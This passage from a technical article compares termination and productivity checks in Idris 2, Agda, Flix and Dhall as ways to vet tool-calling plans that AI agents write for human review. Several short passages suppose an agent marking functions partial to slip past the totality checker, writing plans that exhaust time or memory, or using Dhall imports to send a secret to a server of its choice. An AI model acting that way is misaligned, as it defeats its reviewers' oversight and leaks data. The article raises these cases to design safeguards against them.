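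2. By Ramsey's theorem, we can select infinitely many moments such that the calls between any two of them always compose to the same matrix, M.
3. Take three selected moments. The calls from the first to the second compose to M, and so do the calls from the second to the third. The calls from the first to the third compose to M × M, but they must also compose to M. Hence M × M = M, and M is idempotent.
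4. Since the function passed the test, M has a `<` on its diagonal. The argument in that position shrinks between each selected moment and the next, forever, which is impossible.

If several functions call each other, an infinite run must call at least one of them infinitely often, and the same proof applies to that function.

Idris 2's *Core.Termination.SizeChange*, the source file for this test, follows the procedure closely. It starts with the matrices of the direct calls and composes each new matrix with the ones it already has until no new ones appear. It then picks out the idempotent loops and looks for one without a `<` on the diagonal. It also keeps the sequence of calls that produced each matrix, for use in the error message. Idris checks the functions in this file only for coverage and doesn't require them to pass the termination test.

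### What size-change analysis adds

A search for a lexicographic order would also accept `drain`, as Jacques says of his own example. The two methods come apart when arguments change places. Suppose the firm wants to take invoices from the two queues in turn:

```
alternate : List Invoice -> List Invoice -> Plan ()
alternate [] ns = drain [] ns
alternate (u :: us) ns =
  Call (Remind u) (\_ => alternate ns us)
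```

After each reminder the queues swap roles, so the next invoice comes from the other one. The matrix for this call is

```
               new first    new second
old first          ?            <
old second         =            ?
```

Neither argument is smaller than or equal to its own earlier value, so the search for a lexicographic order fails immediately. Size-change analysis composes the single-call matrix with itself. After two calls, both queues are back in their original places and each is one invoice shorter, which gives the matrix B from before. The rule requires a `<` on the diagonal of idempotent matrices only. The matrices for one call and three calls aren't idempotent, because the queues have swapped places. B is the only idempotent matrix here, and it passes because both queues got shorter.

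Programmers may rarely need this. In *Size change of higher order arguments*, a 2008 thread on the Agda mailing list, Danielsson gave addition with swapped arguments as an example, but couldn't remember ever having written a realistic function that needed it. A reply mentions that some implementations of merging, which combines two lists into one, also swap arguments. An agent might occasionally write a similar plan, such as one that takes turns between queues, but lexicographic descent probably covers most plans.

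Size-change analysis also deals with functions that call each other. Suppose `groups` goes through a list of customers, each with a list of unpaid invoices. It passes the first customer's invoices and the list of remaining customers to a second function, `group`, which sends the reminders and then calls `groups` on the remaining customers. The list of customers gets shorter in the first call (`<`) and stays the same in the second (`=`). `<` followed by `=` is `<`, so each call to `groups` receives a shorter list than the previous one. Abel and Altenkirch work through a function with the same structure that flattens a list of lists.

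The analysis can be slow because the number of different matrices can grow exponentially with the size of the program. Lee and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, though possibly only after a very long time. A function with four arguments already has 3¹⁶ possible matrices, or about 43 million, although a typical function produces only a few of them. Lee and colleagues also report a much faster algorithm for programs in which each old argument relates to at most one new argument and vice versa, as in `drain`. An executor that checks plans from untrusted agents should still put a time limit on the check, because someone could write a short plan that takes a very long time to check.

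### When the argument comes from a tool

In all these plans, the recursive call receives something that the function already had. A plan can also go back to the billing system for a fresh list:

```
untilClear : List Invoice -> Plan ()
untilClear [] = Done ()
untilClear (inv :: rest) =
  Call (Remind inv) (\_ =>
    Call ListOpen (\invs => untilClear invs))
```

The new argument, `invs`, is the billing system's response. Nothing in the program text relates it to `inv :: rest`, so the matrix has a single entry, `?`. Composing the matrix with itself gives `?` again, so it is idempotent. Because it also has no `<`, the checker rejects the plan.

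This decision is right because the billing system may return the same list every time. Even if the firm knew that every customer pays within an hour of a reminder, the compiler could not use that knowledge. A limit on the number of rounds, as for `nag`, would add an argument that counts down, which would put a `<` on the diagonal.

The function `calls` also uses an answer in its recursive call, but it passes the check because the answer only selects a subtree of the plan. In `untilClear`, the answer itself has to be smaller, but a tool can return any value of the right type.

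### Which test does Agda use?

Agda's documentation doesn't make clear whether Agda uses size-change termination. The manual describes structural recursion and lexicographic descent but doesn't mention size-change termination. An old Agda wiki page says that Agda hasn't implemented it, but the page was last modified in December 2018 and is labelled as probably out of date.

The source code settles the question. The documentation of Agda's termination module, for the development version 2.9.0, gives the rule from Lee and colleagues, namely that every idempotent matrix from a function to itself must have a decreasing argument. It calls this "strictly more liberal than searching for a lexicographic order". The source of Agda 2.8.0 contains the same comment. (The module can also take account of guardedness, which matters for plans meant to run forever.)

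Agda's users and developers had noticed the mismatch before. When someone linked to the wiki page, Danielsson (2019) replied in *Totality checking in Agda* that Agda had long supported "some kind of size-change termination". Rowe (2024), in *Agda Termination Checker Implements Size-Change Termination?*, tested this with a function that takes two numbers and makes three kinds of recursive call. In one, both numbers shrink. In each of the other two, one number is smaller than its old value and the other has no known relation to its own. Each number lacks a known relation in one of those calls, so no lexicographic order can exist. The size-change test accepts the function, and so did Agda.

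The example behind the wiki page's claim doesn't show that Agda lacked size-change analysis. It is a function over binary numerals that calls itself on `c1 x` when given `c0 (c0 x)`. Agda rejected it, although `c1 x` has one constructor fewer. Lee and colleagues compare arguments in one step and analyze call chains in another, and the example tests only the first step. Since `c1 x` isn't a part of `c0 (c0 x)`, a size-change checker that compares arguments by their parts also enters a `?` and rejects the function.

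Agda goes beyond the three basic entries. According to the Agda 2.5.2 documentation, its matrices can record how many constructors an argument has gained or lost, so a later decrease of two makes up for an increase of one. With unlimited counting, there would be infinitely many possible matrices, and the checker might never finish. Agda therefore stops counting at a cutoff and, according to the 2.7.0 documentation, treats any larger increase as unknown.

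### Coverage and strict positivity

A termination test checks only the calls in a program, so it can't detect a missing case. Suppose the agent omits the last line of `drain`. The one remaining recursive call shortens the urgent queue, so the test accepts the function. The plan then crashes as soon as the urgent queue is empty and the normal queue isn't.

The coverage check finds the gap by splitting the arguments into their constructors. If the urgent queue is `u :: us`, the second line of the definition applies, whatever is in the normal queue. If the urgent queue is empty, the normal queue is either `[]`, which the first line handles, or `n :: ns`, which no line handles. The compiler reports `drain [] (n :: ns)` as missing.

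Strict positivity is the name of the rule that keeps `Plan` from appearing to the left of an arrow in its own constructors. Without it, a program could run forever even though no function in it calls itself:

```
data Bad : Type where
  MkBad : (Bad -> Nat) -> Bad

self : Bad -> Nat
self (MkBad f) = f (MkBad f)
```

The function `self` takes out the function `f` stored in its argument and applies it to that same argument. The definition covers every case and contains no recursive call, so the call graph has no arrows and the size-change test accepts it. But evaluating `self (MkBad self)` never ends, because `f` is `self` and the expression reduces to itself. The compiler can prevent this only by rejecting the type `Bad`.

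Strict positivity doesn't exclude every type that allows endless recursion. The checker accepts functions over plan trees because it assumes that a function's result is no larger than the function itself. Abel and Altenkirch show that this assumption fails if a constructor can hold a function that works on values of every type, including the type being defined. For example, the identity function returns whatever it receives, so applying it to the value that contains it returns that whole value, which is larger than the function. A recursive function that relies on the assumption can then loop forever, so their language excludes such constructors as well.

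### Switching the check on in Idris 2 and Flix

In Idris 2, the programmer chooses one of three requirements for each function:

| Keyword | What the compiler requires |
|---|---|
| `partial` | no totality requirement |
| `covering` | a case for every possible input |
| `total` | coverage and termination |

The `total` keyword goes before the function's type. The directive `%default total` applies to the rest of a file, and the compiler flag is `--total`. Idris 2 defaults to `covering`, but the Idris manual's chapter on theorem proving still describes a more permissive default that allows all well-typed definitions.

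Idris 2 enforces these requirements in the source file *TTImp.ProcessDecls.Totality*. The compiler checks data types for strict positivity even where totality is not required, because a later definition may depend on the result. It reports totality errors only at the end of a file or a batch of definitions, because it has to check functions that call each other as a group.

A reviewer can't rely on `%default total` alone when an agent has written the file, because the agent can still mark individual functions as `partial`. Requiring the main plan to be `total` prevents it from calling partial functions, but the agent may still be able to bypass the totality checker.

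Flix, another functional language, checks that a function ends only if the programmer annotates it with `@Terminates`. The Flix documentation describes a simpler test than the one in Agda or Idris 2. Every recursive call must receive a strict part of one of the function's parameters, and the types involved must be strictly positive. An annotated function may call only other annotated functions. Flix also rejects an annotated function that builds and applies a new function inside its body, even if the new function only adds 1 to a number, because such a function could hide arbitrary computation.

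When a call fails the test, the Flix compiler prints a table of the parameters and arguments involved. If a function over lists calls itself on the whole list `x` instead of the rest of the list, the table lists the argument as "alias of 'x' (not destructured)". A message this specific could help an agent repair its plan on its own.

For functions with several parameters, the documentation states that only one has to shrink in each recursive call, but it doesn't specify whether this must be the same one every time. This matters for a function like `bounce`, where every call shortens one of the queues but the plan may never end.

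The annotation's guarantee is conditional when a function takes another function as an argument. An annotated `map`, which applies a function `f` to each element of a list, ends only if `f` does. Flix checks that each recursive call to `map` gets a shorter list, but it doesn't check `f`, so a reviewer of a Flix plan would also have to check the functions that the plan passes as arguments.

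## How does Dhall guarantee termination without recursion?

Dhall doesn't need a termination test like those in Agda, Idris 2 and Flix, because a Dhall definition can't refer to itself. A name exists only after its definition is complete. An exercise in Dhall's official tutorial shows the effect:

```
let x = "ha"
let x = x ++ "ha"
in  x
```

The `x` to the right of the second equals sign refers to the earlier `x`, so the result is `"haha"`. Without the first line, the compiler reports an unbound variable, and it rejects Turner's `loop` for the same reason. The interpreter also rejects cyclic imports, so two files can't recurse by importing each other.

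### Folds

A plan still has to repeat steps, for example once for each invoice. Dhall has two built-in functions for this, `Natural/fold` and `List/fold`. *Programming in System Fω using Dhall* (Winitzki, 2025) explains that every other loop has to be written using them.

`Natural/fold` applies a function a given number of times. Dhall's standard library illustrates it with

`Natural/fold 3 Text (\(x : Text) -> "A" ++ x) "B"`

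This starts with "B" and puts an "A" in front of it three times, which gives "AAAB". The argument `Text` is the type of the value that passes from one round to the next.

`List/fold` does the same for lists. The list `[2, 3, 5]` is 2 in front of 3 in front of 5 in front of the empty list. The fold replaces each "in front of" with a function `f`, and the empty list with a starting value. In the example from Dhall's library, `f` converts a number to text and joins it to the text so far, and the starting value is "0":

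```
f 2 (f 3 (f 5 "0"))
f 2 (f 3 "50")
f 2 "350"
"2350"
```

The loop ends because the length of the list fixes the number of rounds in advance. `f` receives only a number and some text, so it cannot add another round.

For the same reason, Dhall has no "while" loop. A programmer who wants to imitate one has to set a maximum number of rounds. A proposal on Dhall's forum, *Add built-in arithmetic operations for Naturals and Integers*, includes a function called `foldWhile` that passes a "done" flag along with the current value. Once the flag is set, the remaining rounds change nothing. For example, a program can find the whole-number square root of 10 by counting up from 0 for at most ten rounds and setting the flag when the next number's square would exceed 10. The count reaches 3 after three rounds, the fourth round sets the flag, and the last six do nothing.

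### Could functions bring recursion back?

The function `self` could run forever without calling itself, but it needed the recursive type `Bad`, and Dhall has no recursive type definitions. An ordinary Dhall function can't take itself as an argument either. If `f` takes an argument of type `A` and returns a `B`, its type is `A -> B`. For `f` to accept itself, `A` would have to be the same type as `A -> B`, so `A` would have to contain itself.

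Generic functions, which take a type as an argument, need a more careful proof. For example, one can apply the generic identity function to itself, although this just returns the identity function. Jean-Yves Girard proved in the 1970s that no combination of such functions runs forever in System Fω, the formal language on which Dhall is based. He also showed that endless programs become possible if the type of all types is a member of itself. Dhall avoids this by giving `Type` the type `Kind`, `Kind` the type `Sort`, and `Sort` no type.

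Rosetta Code's *Y combinator* collects versions of the standard self-application trick in many programming languages. Its Dhall entry explains that a true Y combinator is impossible in Dhall and uses `Natural/fold` to imitate recursion up to a chosen depth.

### The invoice plan in Dhall

The plan below imports a local copy of the standard library, which provides `greaterThan` and `map`. The operator `#` joins two lists.

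```
let Prelude = ./Prelude/package.dhall

let Tool = < Remind | Store >
let Step = { tool : Tool, value : Text }
let Invoice = { customer : Text, daysLate : Natural }

let overdue = \(invoices : List Invoice) ->
      List/fold Invoice invoices (List Invoice)
        (\(inv : Invoice) -> \(rest : List Invoice) ->
          if Prelude.Natural.greaterThan inv.daysLate 30
          then [ inv ] # rest
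          else rest)
        ([] : List Invoice)

let plan = \(invoices : List Invoice) ->
      let late = overdue invoices
      let count = Natural/show (List/length Invoice late)
      in  Prelude.List.map Invoice Step
            (\(inv : Invoice) ->
              { tool = Tool.Remind, value = inv.customer })
            late
          # [ { tool = Tool.Store
              , value = "Reminders planned: ${count}" } ]

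in  plan
```

Suppose the billing system again returns invoices A, B and C, which are 45, 12 and 31 days late. If we call the function inside the fold `keep`, then `overdue` evaluates like this:

```
keep A (keep B (keep C []))
keep A (keep B [C])
keep A [C]
[A, C]
```

The rest of the plan turns these two invoices into steps and adds the summary. The normal form of `plan` applied to the three invoices is

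```
[ { tool = < Remind | Store >.Remind, value = "A" }
, { tool = < Remind | Store >.Remind, value = "C" }
, { tool = < Remind | Store >.Store, value = "Reminders planned: 2" }
]
```

A reviewer who has never seen Dhall could probably read this. The loop, the comparison and the helper functions are gone, and each line is one tool call. The brackets also show which tools the plan could have used.

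A normal form can also be longer than the program. With 212 overdue invoices, the list would have 213 entries, and the reviewer might prefer to read the 30-day condition once in the program. But a reviewer can read the program to see the rule and also skim the list for surprises.

### When a step depends on a tool's answer

The Idris version of the plan started with the tool call `ListOpen`. In Dhall, the executor has to fetch the invoices first and pass them to `plan`, because Dhall can't make tool calls during evaluation. For the same reason, the summary counts planned reminders rather than sent ones. If the mail server refuses the message about C, the stored text will still be "Reminders planned: 2", since Dhall computed it before the executor sent anything.

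To report the number that the server accepted, the plan could leave the summary as a function:

`\(accepted : Natural) -> "Reminders sent: ${Natural/show accepted}"`

The executor would count the accepted reminders and then apply the function. JSON can't represent functions, so this plan can't be exported to JSON, which an executor in any language could read. An executor in Haskell can load the plan directly. The tutorial loads a function from a truth value to a list of truth values this way, but warns that Haskell can't load generic functions or functions that take other functions as arguments.

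A plan with a few rounds does not need recursion. It could be a record containing a list of steps and a function that takes their answers and returns a second list. The executor carries out the first list, applies the function to the answers, and carries out the second list. The record's type determines the number of rounds, and a reviewer could inspect each list before its round begins.

Alternatively, the agent can describe the decision as data. If each step had a field `retries : Natural`, the executor could repeat a refused reminder up to that many times. Such a plan can be exported to JSON, but the loop runs in the executor, where Dhall's guarantees don't apply. Each new kind of decision also needs another field and more executor code to interpret it. With enough fields, the executor would become an interpreter for a second programming language, which the firm would also have to check.

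### Encoding recursive types

A plan with many decisions needs the plan tree, in which each tool call contains the plans that may follow it. This is a recursive type, so Dhall has no direct way to define it. The standard solution, called Church encoding, represents a tree as a function that receives the tree's type and constructors as arguments. For reminders that the mail server may accept or refuse, the type is

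```
let Tree =
      forall (Plan : Type) ->
      forall (done : Plan) ->
      forall (remind : { to : Text, accepted : Plan
                       , refused : Plan } -> Plan) ->
        Plan
```

and a plan that tries customer C twice is

```
let twice : Tree =
      \(Plan : Type) ->
      \(done : Plan) ->
      \(remind : { to : Text, accepted : Plan
                 , refused : Plan } -> Plan) ->
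        remind
          { to = "C"
          , accepted = done
          , refused =
              remind { to = "C", accepted = done, refused = done }
          }
```

`Plan`, `done` and `remind` are only parameters here, so nothing refers to itself. *Fun with Boehm-Berarduccin encoding, in Dhall, where you really need it* (derrickturk, 2021) uses the same method to describe a person whose children are also persons.

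Whoever uses the tree chooses what the parameters mean. To find the maximum number of tool calls, they can set `Plan` to `Natural`, `done` to 0, and `remind` to a function that adds one to the larger of its two branches. The inner reminder in `twice` then evaluates to 1 and the whole tree to 2. An encoded tree is therefore its own fold, and the computation terminates because the tree is finite.

The encoding makes some operations slow. Removing the first step from an encoded plan may require going through the whole plan. *Efficiency of Lambda-Encodings in Total Type Theory* describes such inefficiency as the traditional objection to representing data as functions.

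Getting an encoded tree out of Dhall takes extra work too. According to a reply to TheShahin's question, *encoding recursive types to json using dhall*, the JSON exporter can't handle user-defined recursive types, only the standard library's type for JSON. The agent can convert the tree by choosing that type as `Plan`. For executors written in Haskell, the tutorial warns against automatically deriving a decoder for recursive types, because the decoder will fail or, if two types refer to each other, never finish. An executor with such a decoder could hang while reading a plan, even though Dhall guarantees that evaluating the plan ends.

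### What a plan may import

A Dhall file can import other files, web pages and environment variables, which are settings that the operating system passes to a program. The interpreter fetches all imports before it evaluates anything, so a slow server can delay it. After that, each import behaves like a constant, so a plan can't fetch the same page twice and react to the difference. It also can't build a web address out of a customer's name, because addresses must appear literally in the program.

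The plan may still give a different result tomorrow. Winitzki describes a test server that returns a new random string on every request, so a one-line program that imports it gives a different result each time. A plan can also specify a fallback for an import that fails. An example in Learn X in Y minutes' *Where X=Dhall* reads the user's home directory from an environment variable and falls back to "none" if the variable doesn't exist. A plan with a fallback could be harmless on the reviewer's computer and do something else on the executor's.

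The programmer can prevent such changes by adding a SHA-256 hash to an import. A hash is a short fingerprint of data, and finding different data with the same SHA-256 hash is practically impossible. Dhall computes the hash from the normal form of the imported expression, so comments and layout don't affect it. In the tutorial's example, a file contains `1`. Replacing that with `if True then 1 else 2` leaves the hash unchanged, but replacing it with `2` makes the import fail. The hash also covers everything the imported file imports in turn.

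A simpler safeguard for agent plans is for the executor to run the exact normal form that the reviewer approved. A normal form contains no imports, so the executor doesn't need to evaluate the original again.

This doesn't help if the import itself does damage. The tutorial shows how to read an access token from an environment variable and send it to GitHub in the header of a web request. An agent that can write files could presumably use the same feature to send a secret to a server of its choice while the reviewer's computer was working out the normal form. It seems safest to scan a plan for imports before normalizing it and allow only those on a fixed list.

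### Limits on text

Dhall can join pieces of text, insert values into them, and search and replace. It can't test whether two texts are equal, measure a text's length or sort texts alphabetically. According to Winitzki, this is deliberate, to stop people from parsing text in Dhall or using text where they should define a type.

Dhall can't compare customers' names, so a Dhall version of the invoice plan's `pairUp`, which puts two neighbouring invoices for the same customer into one email, would need customer numbers from the billing system. Dhall can't do arithmetic on dates either, which is why `Invoice` has a field for the number of days late instead of a due date.

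Dhall has no operation that turns text into a truth value or a number, so the text in a customer record can't affect which tool calls the plan contains. It can only appear inside a step, where a reviewer will see it.

The one exception is the keyword `assert`, which lets a programmer require two expressions, including text, to have the same normal form. If they differ, the compiler rejects the whole program. The compiler compares them before evaluation, so an assertion is useful mainly for values that are already available. For instance, once the executor has supplied the invoices, an assertion could be used to reject any plan with more than 500 steps.

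### Gonzalez's argument and the Ackermann function

Dhall's author, Gabriella Gonzalez, values guaranteed termination mainly for the other restrictions it requires. One is a ban on arbitrary side effects. *Why Dhall advertises the absence of Turing-completeness* points out that these can reintroduce recursion. If a program can change its memory, it can define a function that calls whatever function is stored at a certain location, then store the new function there so that it calls itself.

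Gonzalez's second reason is marketing. People who dislike programmable configuration files tend to demand that a configuration language not be "Turing-complete" (able to express every possible computation), and they can see from the label that Dhall is meant for them.

To show how little termination promises by itself, she published a short program for the Ackermann function. Escardo (2026), in *gist.Ackermann*, gives the usual equations:

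```
A(0, n)         = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0)     = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))
```

Her *Ackermann function in Dhall* replaces the recursion with two folds. With the type arguments that Dhall requires, it looks like this:

```
let iterate = \(f : Natural -> Natural) -> \(n : Natural) ->
      Natural/fold (n + 1) Natural f 1

let increment = \(n : Natural) -> n + 1

let ackermann = \(m : Natural) ->
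      Natural/fold m (Natural -> Natural) iterate increment

in  ackermann
```

`iterate` takes a function `f` and returns a new one that applies `f` to 1, n + 1 times in total. The fold in `ackermann` starts with `increment` and applies `iterate` to it m times, so the value that passes from round to round is itself a function. Each round produces a function that grows much faster than the last:

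| m | A(m, n) |
|---|---|
| 0 | n + 1 |
| 1 | n + 2 |
| 2 | 2n + 3 |
| 3 | 2ⁿ⁺³ − 3 |

For m = 4, the first values are 13 and 65,533. The third, A(4, 2), is 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ − 3, a number with 19,729 digits. The program computes it by repeatedly adding 1, so no computer will ever finish, although the proof that it terminates is correct. Idris' *Properties of Ackermann functions* notes that the function grows faster than any primitive recursive function. Folds can produce such growth when they pass functions from round to round, but not when they pass only numbers.

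Memory can run out just as easily. Winitzki's example doubles a one-letter text 50 times, which would fill more than a petabyte. He thinks a programmer is unlikely to write this by accident, but a malicious one could do it on purpose. A reviewer's computer therefore needs a limit on time and memory before it evaluates an agent's plan, as it would for a language with ordinary loops.

Gonzalez may be underselling termination slightly, since Dhall's normal forms and hashes depend on it. If ordinary plans could run forever, some would never produce a list of steps for a reviewer to read. A Dhall plan that hits a generous time limit is either enormous or very strange, and the reviewer can reject it without wondering whether it contains an accidental infinite loop.

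### Complaints and maintenance

In April 2026, a developer of GHCup, an installer for Haskell tools, asked on the Haskell forum for alternatives to Dhall. The thread, *Config languages (and Dhall)*, begins with four complaints: Dhall can't compare text, deeply nested tables are hard to update, the syntax is verbose, and maintenance "seems to be on life support".

The most detailed reply agreed that the bans on text comparison and recursion are too restrictive. It described the type system as both too strict, because programmers have to write out type arguments for basic operations, and too weak to manipulate records as a configuration language should. It also complained that a syntax error in a large file can produce an error message about a comma at the far end. But it praised web imports, default values for records and the absence of side effects.

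Several people recommended Nickel, a configuration language that allows infinite loops but not arbitrary side effects. One of them asked how an infinite loop differs in practice from a Dhall program that takes 10⁹⁹ years to finish. The difference matters little to someone who only wants to protect the executor, because a time limit stops both.

Some of these complaints matter less when an agent writes the program. Typing out every type argument is tedious for a person but easy for a language model. The misplaced error messages could be a bigger problem, since an agent relies on them to repair a rejected plan.

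Dhall is still maintained, but the project is quiet. In December 2025, the newest topic on its forum was nine months old. The standard library has reached version 23.1.0, slightly newer than the version in Winitzki's book of November 2025. Debian's testing and unstable branches carry version 1.42.3 of the Dhall package. In a January 2020 review of the language, Gonzalez predicted that text was the feature most likely to change. Dhall has since added search and replace for text, but programmers still can't compare two text values, such as names.

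## How can a plan meant to run forever pass the check?

The firm might prefer a service that lists the open invoices and sends the reminders every morning, so that nobody has to start the invoice plan by hand. This service should never stop, so a check that requires every run to end must reject it. As a plan tree, the service would refer to itself at the end of each day, just as `nag` did at the end of each round.

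Turner raised the same objection to his own proposal. If all programs terminate, how can anyone write an operating system, which turns an endless stream of requests into an endless stream of responses? He answered by adding a second kind of type for endless values, with its own rule for self-reference.

### Data and codata

Turner calls finite values data and possibly infinite values codata, and his language keeps the two apart. A `colist` is the codata version of a list:

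`codata colist a = Conil | a <> colist a`

It is either empty or an element in front of another colist, but unlike a list, it need not ever reach the empty case. The simplest infinite one is

`ones = 1 <> ones`

This looks much like `loop n = 1 + loop n`, from which one could derive 0 = 1. But `+` can't return anything until it has both numbers, whereas `<>` can return the 1 immediately and leave the rest for later. Turner therefore treats any expression with `<>` on the outside as already in normal form.

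Recursion takes data apart, and each call must receive a smaller piece of the argument. Corecursion builds codata, and each call must add something to the result. The arguments can do anything. Turner's stream of Fibonacci numbers uses the function

`f a b = a <> f b (a + b)`

`f 0 1` gives 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. The arguments can grow forever because each call produces a number before making the next call. Turner doesn't allow ordinary recursion over codata, because adding up an infinite colist would never end. He also rules out corecursion that returns data, because data must be finite.

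Productivity replaces termination as the guarantee. A definition is productive if the next piece of its output always arrives in finite time. For the daily service, this means working out the next tool call in finite time after each answer from a tool.

Some programs are hard to write under this rule. The sieve of Eratosthenes produces the primes by crossing out multiples. Turner found that a version in his language needs a bound on the gap between consecutive primes, because without one, nothing in the program shows that the search for the next prime will end.

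A reviewer can still reason with equations, but induction no longer works, because an infinite value has no last element to start from. Turner uses coinduction instead. Two streams are equal if they begin with the same element and their remainders are equal, and the proof may assume the remainders are equal when they have the same form as the original streams. For example, if `x = 1 <> x` and `y = 1 <> y`, both streams begin with 1 and their remainders are `x` and `y` again, so they are equal.

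### Defining a service by its next tool call

Agda defines codata by what one can observe of it. Agda's *Coinduction*, a chapter of the manual, gives this type of infinite streams:

```
record Stream (A : Set) : Set where
  coinductive
  field
    hd : A
    tl : Stream A
```

A stream allows two observations: `hd` gives its first element and `tl` gives the rest. To define a stream, the programmer writes down the result of each observation:

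```
repeat : {A : Set} -> A -> Stream A
hd (repeat x) = x
tl (repeat x) = repeat x
```

The left-hand sides are copatterns, a notation for infinite structures that Abel, Pientka and colleagues developed in *Copatterns*. *Classical (Co)Recursion* (Downen and Ariola, 2021) explains that copatterns follow the shape of a function's output, whereas patterns follow the shape of its input. Agda computes a piece of `repeat x` only when something applies `hd` or `tl` to it.

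A service needs only one observation, its next tool call. Abel, Adelsberger and Setzer (2016), in *Interactive Programming in Agda*, use this idea to turn Hancock and Setzer's trees into codata. A simplified version of their type looks like this:

```
mutual
  record Service : Set where
    coinductive
    field next : Step

  data Step : Set where
    call : (tool : Tool) -> (Answer tool -> Service) -> Step

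open Service
```

`Tool` and `Answer` are the same as in the plan tree, except for one added tool, `Sleep`, which returns the next morning. The type that Abel and colleagues use also lets a program end with a result. `Step` has no constructor for that, so a `Service` always has another tool call to make.

We can now write the daily service (Agda writes `∷` where Idris writes `::`):

```
mutual
  daily : Service
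  next daily = call ListOpen (\ invs -> send (overdue invs))

  send : List Invoice -> Service
  next (send []) = call Sleep (\ _ -> daily)
  next (send (inv ∷ rest)) =
    call (Remind inv) (\ _ -> send rest)
```

If invoices A and C are overdue, the service calls `ListOpen`, `Remind A`, `Remind C` and `Sleep`, then `ListOpen` again the next morning. The executor works as before, except that it never reaches `Done`. Abel and colleagues also wrote their executor in Agda and had to label it `NON_TERMINATING` because running an infinite tree never ends, but the interactive programs themselves don't need this label.

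Productivity is a much weaker guarantee than termination. A version of `nag` that never stops would pass the check if it were written as a `Service`, because it makes a tool call in every round. If the agent left out `Sleep`, the service could email the same customers all day.

The reviewer can rule this out by asking for a value of type `Stream (Plan Nat)`, an endless stream of finite plans, one for each day. The executor runs each plan to its end and waits until morning before taking the next. With an Agda version of `invoicePlan`, the whole service is `repeat invoicePlan`. Tomorrow's plan can't depend on today's result unless `tl` becomes a function that takes that result as its argument.

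### The guardedness check

A compiler can't decide in general whether a definition is productive, so Agda checks a simpler condition called guardedness. A definition may refer to itself only beneath the next observation. In `daily`, the observation `next` must yield one tool call, which the right-hand side supplies with `call`. The reference to `send` is inside that call, so it can't be reached until the tool has returned a result.

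The rule excludes definitions such as `next stuck = next stuck`, which answers a request for the next tool call by making the same request again. It also excludes many good definitions. Danielsson, in *Beating the Productivity Checker Using Embedded Languages*, compares two ways to define the natural numbers as a stream. With copatterns, they look like this:

```
from : Nat -> Stream Nat
hd (from n) = n
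tl (from n) = from (suc n)

nats : Stream Nat
hd nats = 0
tl nats = map suc nats
```

Agda accepts `from` and rejects `nats`. The function `map` applies another function, here `suc`, to every element of a stream, so the second element of `nats` is 1, the successor of the first, and the third is 2, the successor of the second. Each number depends only on the one before it, so `nats` is productive. Agda still rejects it because the reference to `nats` is an argument to `map`, and the check doesn't examine the definition of `map`.

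Atkey and McBride's *Productive Coprogramming with Guarded Recursion* defines a function called `maap` that gives the same result as `map` on any finished stream, but waits for two elements before it produces any. If `nats` used `maap`, its second element would depend on its first two elements, including itself, so the program would never produce the 1. A check that treats all functions alike therefore has to reject `nats` whether it uses `map` or `maap`.

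The same problem comes up as soon as the firm wants to reuse code. `send` repeats most of `remindAll`, and it would be better to run the finished `invoicePlan` every day. A helper function can attach a finite plan to the front of a service:

```
andThen : {A : Set} -> Plan A -> Service -> Service
next (andThen (Done _) s) = next s
next (andThen (Call tool k) s) =
  call tool (\ answer -> andThen (k answer) s)

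everyDay : Service
next everyDay = call Sleep (\ _ -> andThen invoicePlan everyDay)
```

Agda accepts `andThen` but rejects `everyDay`, because the recursive reference to `everyDay` passes through `andThen`. The service is still productive for any plan, because `Sleep` always comes first. Without `Sleep`, productivity would depend on the plan. If an agent submitted a plan consisting only of `Done`, computing the next tool call of `everyDay` would lead back to computing that same call, and the service would hang.

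Abel and colleagues had this problem with their own operation for running one program after another. The usual remedy is to copy the helper's definition into the new function, which they describe as tedious.

Danielsson's more systematic remedy is to define a small language in which `map` or `andThen` is a constructor, write the definition in that language, where it is guarded, and then write an interpreter for the language. This can make programs very slow. Computing the nth number in Danielsson's Fibonacci stream takes exponentially many additions in n, whereas the direct definition in a language like Haskell takes only about n. He considers the method more useful for proofs, whose running time rarely matters. If an agent used it for a service, the reviewer would also have to read the interpreter.

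### Sized types and clocks

To accept `everyDay`, the compiler needs only a guarantee that `andThen` never inspects a service beyond the requested observation. Sized types and clocked guarded recursion both express this kind of guarantee in the type of a helper function such as `andThen`.

With sized types, `Service i` is the type of services on which one can safely make `i` observations. The programmer gives the helper the type

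`andThen : {i : Size} {A : Set} -> Plan A -> Service i -> Service i`

which guarantees that the result is at least as deep as the service it received. To define `everyDay` at depth `i`, the compiler has to check that whatever follows `Sleep` has any smaller depth `j`. It may assume that `everyDay` already exists at depth `j`, and `andThen` keeps that depth, so the definition passes. This is an induction on the number of observations. A function that throws away the first step of a service would have a type that loses depth, and the definition would fail.

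Abel and colleagues show the difference with a program that reads a line, stores it in a memory cell, prints it and starts again. They had to override the guardedness check by hand, but the program passes with sized types. The firm could write `andThen` once, with its sized type, and let agents use it in any service. It should not turn on both checks together, because the combination is inconsistent.

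Atkey and McBride start from an idea of Hiroshi Nakano's. For any type A, there is a type ▷A of values that will be available only "tomorrow", where a day is one step in building the stream, not a calendar day. Only a constructor that delivers something today can make use of such a value. The operator for self-reference has the type

fix : (▷A → A) → A

so a definition can refer to itself, but it receives itself only tomorrow.

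This helps with functions that take other functions as arguments. Atkey and McBride define a general function, `mergef`, that merges two streams. It passes the first element of each stream and the merged remainder to a function `f`. The guardedness check rejects `mergef` because `f` might return the remainder unchanged, and then the merged stream would never produce an element. If `f` must have the type `Integer → Integer → ▷Stream → Stream`, it can't return the remainder without putting an element in front of it, so `mergef` is safe.

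Nakano's types alone are too strict for finished streams. A function that takes the first five elements would get the first element immediately but the rest of the stream only one time step later, so it could never return a finite list. Atkey and McBride therefore attach a clock to each stream under construction, and treat a stream that works for every clock as finished. The type of `map` now lets it turn an unfinished stream into another on the same clock, while the type of `maap` accepts only finished streams. As a result, their system accepts `nats` when it is defined with `map` and rejects it when it is defined with `maap`.

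Both methods require more complicated types than the guardedness check, which needs no annotations. Proof assistants have been slow to improve on that check. *Coco* (2025) still describes support for codata in Rocq, Lean and Isabelle/HOL as limited and says Rocq's guardedness check rejects sound definitions. For the daily service, it seems easiest to avoid the problem with `repeat invoicePlan`, which reuses the whole plan and is guarded.

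### Finitely many reads between reports

Suppose that a second agent watches incoming payments and writes reports for the accountant. It should run forever, but it shouldn't read forever without reporting anything. Agda's manual has a type for this, the stream processor:

```
data SP (In Out : Set) : Set where
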